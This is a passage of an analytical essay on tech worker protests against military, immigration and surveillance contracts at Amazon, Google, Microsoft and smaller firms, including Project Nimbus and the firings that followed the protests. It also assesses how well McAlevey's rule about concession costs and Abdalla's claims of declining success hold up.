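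The moratorium, still in force in January 2024, is narrow. Amazon's terms apply it to police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations, and they exempt searches for missing people. That month a Justice Department inventory showed the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to search images and video for items such as weapons. Amazon said the project did not break the moratorium.

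Boag and colleagues present the campaign against face surveillance as one of three successful tech worker campaigns, but their own timeline makes that hard to accept without qualification. Amazon's employees took only two of its seven steps, one of which was the email about Palantir and ICE. The moratorium came two years after the employees' letter, when three companies acted within four days of one another. The Floyd protests, a cause common to all three, explain that timing much better than a two-year-old letter at one of them.

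Boag and colleagues argue that years of research and activism had made a halt to police sales the safe choice, so when public anger rose, companies adopted a remedy that others had already worked out. This is plausible, because Amazon could have answered the Floyd protests with a donation and a statement, as many companies did, but it chose the measure that its critics, including its own employees, had been demanding since 2018. It is impossible to tell whether Amazon would have acted without the employees, because the ACLU and the researchers were making the same demand and had made it first. Boag and colleagues also warn that without legislation the companies could resume sales once they stop fearing a backlash.

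### What a concession costs

Boag and colleagues borrow a rule for predicting which campaigns will win from Jane McAlevey, a union organizer and scholar: "High concession costs require high power." A vocal minority of janitors can win demands that cost their employer little, but nurses who want a hospital to hire more staff per patient may have to strike. In McAlevey's account, workers get power from numbers, so organizers have to recruit people who do not already agree with them until they have a supermajority and can credibly threaten the employer with a crisis.

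The big contracts fit the rule well. The contracts that Microsoft's employees opposed ranged from $19.4 million for ICE to $10 billion for JEDI, and a few hundred signers could not cause a crisis. Palantir stood to lose even more in proportion, since government data work was the core of its business. In August 2019, it renewed an ICE contract worth tens of millions of dollars. It did not change course when more than 60 of its employees then petitioned management only to give the ICE profits to charity, or when more than 2,000 students vowed that autumn not to work there.

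Salesforce also kept its CBP contract after hundreds of its employees criticized it in June 2018. It made a much less expensive concession instead. In *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado 2019), a spokesperson said that conversations with staff had led the company to create an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology.

Two smaller companies did drop ICE as a customer. One was Chef, a Seattle firm that sold software for configuring servers automatically and had an ICE contract worth about $95,000. In September 2019 a former employee, Seth Vargo, learned of the contract and deleted open-source code he had written that Chef's customers relied on, which broke some of their systems. The chief executive defended the contract at first, but reversed his position within a week as employees also objected. Chef said it would let its ICE and CBP contracts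 expire over the following year, much as Google did with Maven. The archive's entry incorrectly says that Chef canceled the ICE contract.

In September 2020, Hootsuite, which makes tools for managing social media accounts, backed out of a new deal with ICE about a day after a training specialist named Sam Anderson tweeted about it. Many employees had opposed the deal internally, and social media managers at client companies were among those who reacted angrily to the news. The deal was reportedly worth about $500,000 over three years.

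GitHub does not fit the rule. Microsoft had bought the code-hosting site in 2018, and in October 2019 GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, told staff that the company would renew a $200,000 license with ICE. GitHub employees protested publicly, and *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) reported that Microsoft employees had circulated a letter supporting them. Five people left GitHub over the contract in the weeks before its annual conference, where demonstrators set up a replica of a detention cage. In December, 167 outside developers signed their own letter. GitHub kept the contract, although it was less than half the size of the one Hootsuite gave up and the protest was larger and longer.

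Friedman said the license revenue was not material to GitHub. He also promised $500,000 to nonprofits that helped immigrants, so GitHub was willing to pay more than the license brought in rather than cancel it.

A defender of McAlevey's rule can reply that the cost of the concession included the precedent it would set, which put Microsoft's whole government business at stake as well as GitHub's license fee. If GitHub had refused ICE on ethical grounds, Microsoft's employees would have asked why their own company still served the agency, and Microsoft was then weeks away from winning JEDI. This is probably right, but it makes the rule hard to test. If cost includes precedent, and the main evidence of a costly precedent is that the company refused, then the rule fits every outcome and predicts none. A fair test would need an estimate of the cost beforehand, for instance from the share of a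 company's sales, or its parent's, that comes from government.

Wayfair raises the same difficulty. The online furniture retailer sold $200,000 worth of bedroom furniture to a contractor that ran shelters for migrant children. In June 2019, more than 500 employees signed a petition against the sale and hundreds walked out, a stronger protest than any at Chef or Hootsuite. Wayfair did not cancel the sale, and it gave $100,000 to the Red Cross.

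The number of workers involved does not distinguish the companies that gave way from those that held out, but the kind of customers they had may. Vargo's deletion disrupted Chef's paying customers within hours, and Hootsuite's clients, who used social media professionally, were complaining there. Wayfair's shoppers and GitHub's users were many and scattered, and most of them stayed. McAlevey's remark about creating a crisis for the employer fits these cases better than her insistence on a supermajority, since one former employee created the crisis at Chef.

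### The Google firings

In August 2019 Google employees circulated a petition asking the company not to bid on a large CBP cloud contract or work with ICE. More than a thousand signed, but Google did not make either commitment. In October 2020 The Intercept reported that CBP planned to use Google's cloud AI with surveillance towers that Anduril had built along the border. The report drew on documents from a nonprofit run by Jack Poulson, the scientist who had resigned over Dragonfly.

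By then Google had fired one of the petition's organizers. In November 2019 it put two employees on leave: Rebecca Rivers, who had helped write the petition, and Laurence Berland, who had protested YouTube's handling of hate speech. About 200 people, including Google employees, rallied in support of the two in San Francisco on 22 November. Three days later Google fired both, along with Paul Duke and Sophie Waldman, who had also campaigned against the CBP work.

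Google said it had fired the four for breaching its data-security policies. According to its memo to staff, they had searched for, opened and distributed business information outside the scope of their jobs. Google also accused one of tracking colleagues' calendars. The four replied that Google had long encouraged employees to read one another's documents and had only recently tightened the rules, in vague terms. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule and still be fired for her politics if the company overlooks the same breach by others.

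It was also uncertain whether American law protected them. The National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act together over their working conditions, and a protest about a customer does not obviously qualify. The four announced in December 2019 that they would file charges with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the act. A year later the board's lawyers issued a complaint over Berland and over Kathryn Spiers, whom Google had fired for adding a pop-up notice about labor rights to colleagues' browsers. The complaint did not cover Rivers, Duke and Waldman, the three who had protested the CBP work.

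That changed in 2021 under a new acting general counsel. Anway, then a Harvard law student, reported the official's conclusion that Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing the three. The general counsel acts as a prosecutor, so this conclusion was not a verdict. In November 2021 Rivers, Duke and Waldman also sued Google for breach of contract. They argued that its code of conduct, which included the motto "don't be evil", had obliged them to speak up. The archive records that both cases were filed but gives no result for either, and neither is known to have produced a ruling on whether the firings were lawful.

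On 4 January 2021, after over a year of preparation, more than 200 employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, named for Google's parent company. Membership reached 800 by mid-February. Union organizing followed protests over contracts, the same order that Tan, Luka and Mazo found across the industry. The founders wanted a say in what Google builds and better treatment for its temporary and contract staff, who made up more than half of its workforce and could join the union.

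The organizers chose to form a minority union, which needs no election and can start with any number of members but has no legal right to make Google bargain with it. The 800 people were well under 1% of those who worked for the company. In March 2022, ten contractors at Google Fiber, the company's internet service, voted to join and became the union's first unit with bargaining rights. Their concerns were pay, staffing and safety.

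## Project Nimbus and the protests since 2021

In April 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to move the government's computing to the cloud. The companies supply storage, processing power and AI services to ministries, the military and other state bodies, and have built data centers in Israel to do so. The contract initially runs for seven years, but according to an internal Google report quoted in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025), Israel can extend it to as many as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

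Nimbus is harder to protest than Maven was. Maven had an obvious military purpose, but a cloud contract gives the customer general tools, including face detection, image sorting and object tracking in Google's case. A health ministry and an intelligence agency can use the same tools, and the engineers who maintain them may never learn who is using them.

### A contract written with protest in mind

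Google's employees had ended the company's work on Maven by making it unwilling to renew the contract. Israeli officials made that harder to repeat with Nimbus. In May 2021, reporters asked Zviel Ganz, a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry, whether the companies could shut down services. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he replied, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Ganz added that they also could not deny service to particular government entities, so Google could not refuse to serve the army while continuing to serve schools.

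In Orbach (2021), *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done*, Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, promised to fulfill the whole Nimbus contract "even if there are Google employees that oppose working with Israel".

More of the contract's terms became public in October 2025, when +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published an investigation that The Wire reprinted. The reporters had obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalized version of the contract. Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. If they suspend it, they face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. Israel may use any service it likes as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

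The same investigation found that Israeli officials had worried that the companies might cut them off under pressure from employees or shareholders. This is rare evidence that a customer took tech worker protest seriously enough to draft a contract against it. The contract also covers cases where a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and bars it from telling Israel. The company must then alert Israel with a coded payment based on the country's dialing code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States. Google and Amazon denied evading their legal obligations.

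Google knew before it bid that it would have little control over how Israel used its software. The internal files obtained by The Intercept contain warnings of "very limited visibility" into that use and of possible links to human rights violations in the West Bank. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy hired by Google, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google estimated that an Israeli data center could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and other private firms. By McAlevey's rule, workers would have needed far more power to win a concession on Nimbus than on Maven.

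Google has said publicly that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". That wording still allows a lot of military computing. According to the internal files, Nimbus would carry unclassified work for the Defense Ministry and for Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, while a separate contract would cover classified work. Google's statement could be accurate about that division, but it is harder to reconcile with the state-owned weapons maker Israel Aerospace Industries being a Nimbus customer, or with the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate saying in February 2024 that Nimbus was helping in battle. Google also says that ministries must follow its acceptable use policy, but it has declined to say which of Israel's demands it accepted. EFF, a digital rights group, has criticized Google for not resolving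 these contradictions.

### The letters of 2021

The archive's entry for 25 May 2021 records that about 600 Amazon employees asked Jeff Bezos to cut all ties with the Israeli military, just after an 11-day war between Israel and Hamas. It does not mention Nimbus. According to the entry for 12 October, more than 90 Google workers and more than 300 Amazon workers had anonymously signed a letter condemning the Nimbus contract, which they said would support surveillance and displacement of Palestinians. The following March, Tan and Nedzhvetskaya added the figure of 2,000 workers "supporting the group", which is a looser measure than signing a letter.

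In May 2021, more than 250 Google employees asked the company in a letter to end contracts with institutions that support Israeli violations of Palestinian rights, including the military, Data Center Dynamics reported. An archive entry dated 18 May almost certainly refers to the same letter, but describes it as a request by Jewish employees for relief money and a statement condemning Israeli attacks. The entry leaves out the demand about contracts, so anyone searching the archive for protests against military contracts would miss it.

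Even counting that letter, far fewer Google workers signed than had signed the Maven petition or the 2019 petition against working with the border agencies. Fear is one likely reason, since Google had fired organizers in 2019 and the October signers hid their names. The subject also divided the staff more than drone video had. According to the archive, the Jewish employees who wrote in May had formed a new group because some did not feel safe expressing anti-Zionist views in the official one.

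The October letter grew into No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by workers at both companies and two outside groups, Jewish Voice for Peace and MPower Change. It demanded that Google and Amazon cancel Nimbus. In March 2022 Google gave Ariel Koren, a marketing manager and one of the contract's most outspoken opponents, 17 days to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. She called this retaliation and resigned that August. The National Labor Relations Board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence.

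### The sit-ins and the firings

The public snapshot ends in April 2022, so it contains none of the later protests. The largest came after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Zelda Montes, one of the workers involved, says in Michigan Public (2024) that by then the campaign's members had raised Nimbus with Google's leaders, spoken at company town halls and handed out fliers in the offices. During a company presentation at a conference, a Google engineer shouted that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". Google fired him in March 2024.

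On 16 April the campaign held sit-ins at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California, with more than 100 protesters in all. Protesters in Sunnyvale occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine employees, and Google fired 28 the next day.

Google called the protests part of a long campaign by people who mostly didn't work there. It said the protesters had physically impeded colleagues and kept them out of company facilities, according to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024). The campaign called the firings retaliation and said some of those fired had not directly taken part. Three of the fired workers repeated this in The Nation (2024) and said the first round of firings included 30 workers.

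Within a week Google fired about 20 more, which brought the campaign's total to around 50. Axios' *Google fires more employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel* (2024) quoted a spokesperson as saying that every one of them had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone who stood near a sit-in to film it or hand out fliers might not count as a participant to the campaign but could count as "involved in disruptive activity" to Google. Google did not publish evidence on each case, so outsiders can't tell how many of the dismissals depended on that difference.

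Google's attitude had changed since 2018, when executives held hours of open meetings about Maven. Two days after the sit-ins, Sundar Pichai told staff that "this is a business", and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". The reprimand came at the end of *Building for our AI future*, a long memo about reorganizing AI teams.

Google kept the contract. The protest also spread to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, where about 200 employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to drop its military customers. They based their request on Google's 2018 AI Principles.

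### No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft had competed for Nimbus and lost, reportedly in part because it was less willing than Google and Amazon to accept Israel's conditions. But it sold cloud and AI services to Israel's Defense Ministry under separate contracts, and employees who opposed those sales formed a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service.

The campaign mainly protested by interrupting company events. In April 2025, engineer Ibtihal Aboussad interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event and called the company's AI chief a war profiteer. In May, another engineer, Joe Lopez, interrupted Satya Nadella's keynote at a developer conference. Microsoft fired both engineers.

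That month Microsoft (2025) announced the results of a review, which it said was a response to concerns from employees and the public about press reports that Israel was using the company's technology to target civilians. Microsoft said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what Israel did on a government cloud run by other providers.

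On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Later that month current and former employees and local activists set up an encampment at the headquarters in Redmond, Washington. On 26 August seven people occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president, and livestreamed the occupation. LeadDev reported that they renamed the building after Mai Ubeid, a Palestinian engineer killed in Gaza.

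Police arrested all seven. Only two, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, were current employees, according to CTech. Microsoft fired both for what it called serious breaches of its policies and code of conduct. It also fired Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, who had joined protests on its premises, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*.

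On 25 September Microsoft met part of the campaign's demands. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Defense Ministry. The second review had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's report, including information about Israel's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

### Protest or press

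No Azure for Apartheid claimed the decision as a victory. In a statement to The Verge that TechYes reprinted, the group noted that Microsoft had acted less than a month after the sit-in. However, Microsoft had opened the review eleven days before the sit-in. Smith thanked The Guardian and did not mention the protests, but Microsoft had an obvious reason not to credit the protesters, since it had just fired people for occupying his office.

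The Guardian's reporting looks like the decisive difference between Microsoft's two reviews. Employees were protesting before both. The first review had only general allegations to examine and found nothing, while the second had the newspaper's specific allegations and found evidence within six weeks. Smith explained that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not look up without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. The protests also grew more disruptive in August, so the reporting was not the only change.

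Still, the Guardian had drawn on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. If some of those sources were employees who objected to the work, they may have done more to end it than the protesters in Smith's office. The protesters may also have helped by making it embarrassing for Microsoft to dismiss the story as it had dismissed the earlier allegations in May.

The concession was narrow, since Microsoft kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. If it did, the concession ended Microsoft's part in the surveillance but did not help the Palestinians whose calls Israel recorded.

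Microsoft went further in June 2026, announcing stricter human rights checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to the Hebrew article *After the Storm over the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026). These measures resemble what Microsoft employees asked for in their 2018 letter about ICE, though the reporting channels still leave the decision with management.

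It did not satisfy the campaign. A technician at Microsoft in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, and urged colleagues to use their power as the people who build Microsoft's technology, according to ynet's Hebrew report of 1 July, *Join the Workers' Intifada* (2026). In August, a year after the encampment, organizers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

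### Google returns to the Pentagon

In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. The change removed the only published rule that employees could cite against a military contract. A few months later Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of how customers used its technology in conflict zones. The Intercept noted that the board gave Google's existing AI Principles as one of its reasons.

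In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own executives to refuse those uses too.

Workers had rarely organized a letter across companies before. They hoped to answer the old objection that someone else will take the work by getting the likely replacements to refuse it too. This attempt failed because OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

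Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon in April 2026, and employees wrote letters opposing it that month. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionize, with military work among their grievances. A union gives employees some protection and a lasting organization, which the Maven petitioners never had. But when British law compels an employer to recognize a union, it requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognize the union and still refuse to discuss its customers.

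Some employees have acted alone. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. The day after the April announcement, she stopped working, using a combination of sick leave and vacation. She resigned in October, citing Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In a letter to colleagues she urged them to "stay human". Other AI researchers had quit that autumn because they feared AI might turn against humanity, but Liguori objected to what her employer was already doing. The archive's rules would exclude her sick-out, her resignation and the Italian technician's departure.

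### Are successes getting rarer?

Abdalla thinks that tech workers win less often than they used to, partly because companies have adapted by retaliating more and signing contracts that worker pressure cannot end. Nimbus and the firings of 2024 fit this description closely.

However, his newspaper count of actions at Google and Microsoft does not directly test it. Two people read the 1,201 articles with promising headlines and recorded what the workers did, when and why. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests such as petitions were the most common, at 22% each, followed by lawsuits at 16%. The readers did not record whether the workers got what they wanted, so the count can show that reported protest fell, but not that a smaller share of it succeeded.

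Abdalla relies on examples to argue that protests have become less successful. He contrasts recent failures with Maven and Dragonfly, which he describes as quick victories. But Dragonfly ended for several reasons, and two victories are a small base for measuring a decline. Microsoft employees' protests over ICE, JEDI and the Army headset failed in those same years, so success may already have been rare and become only slightly rarer.

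Abdalla also asked current and recently departed employees of the two companies who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They repeatedly picked the most and least effective of four actions, then the most and least risky. They generally thought that riskier actions had more impact, and among protests they rated strikes and disruptive workplace actions highest for both risk and impact. Only five people completed the full set, and their answers show what activists believe works, not what has changed companies' behavior. As a remedy, Abdalla proposes a "radical flank", a faction whose larger demands and more extreme tactics would make moderate protesters look reasonable by comparison, though he acknowledges that research on whether such factions help is mixed.

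Microsoft's decision came six months after his data end, and it counts against part of his argument. The company fired protesters in August 2025 and made a concession in September, so retaliation did not prevent a partial success. The firings may still have kept other employees from joining, which would not show up in a list of protests.

The argument about contracts holds up better, and the documents leaked in October 2025 are stronger evidence for it than the press reports Abdalla had cited. Microsoft could disable services when it found that Israel had broken its terms. Under the reported terms of Nimbus, Google and Amazon would have to pay penalties for doing the same, regardless of how many employees asked them to.
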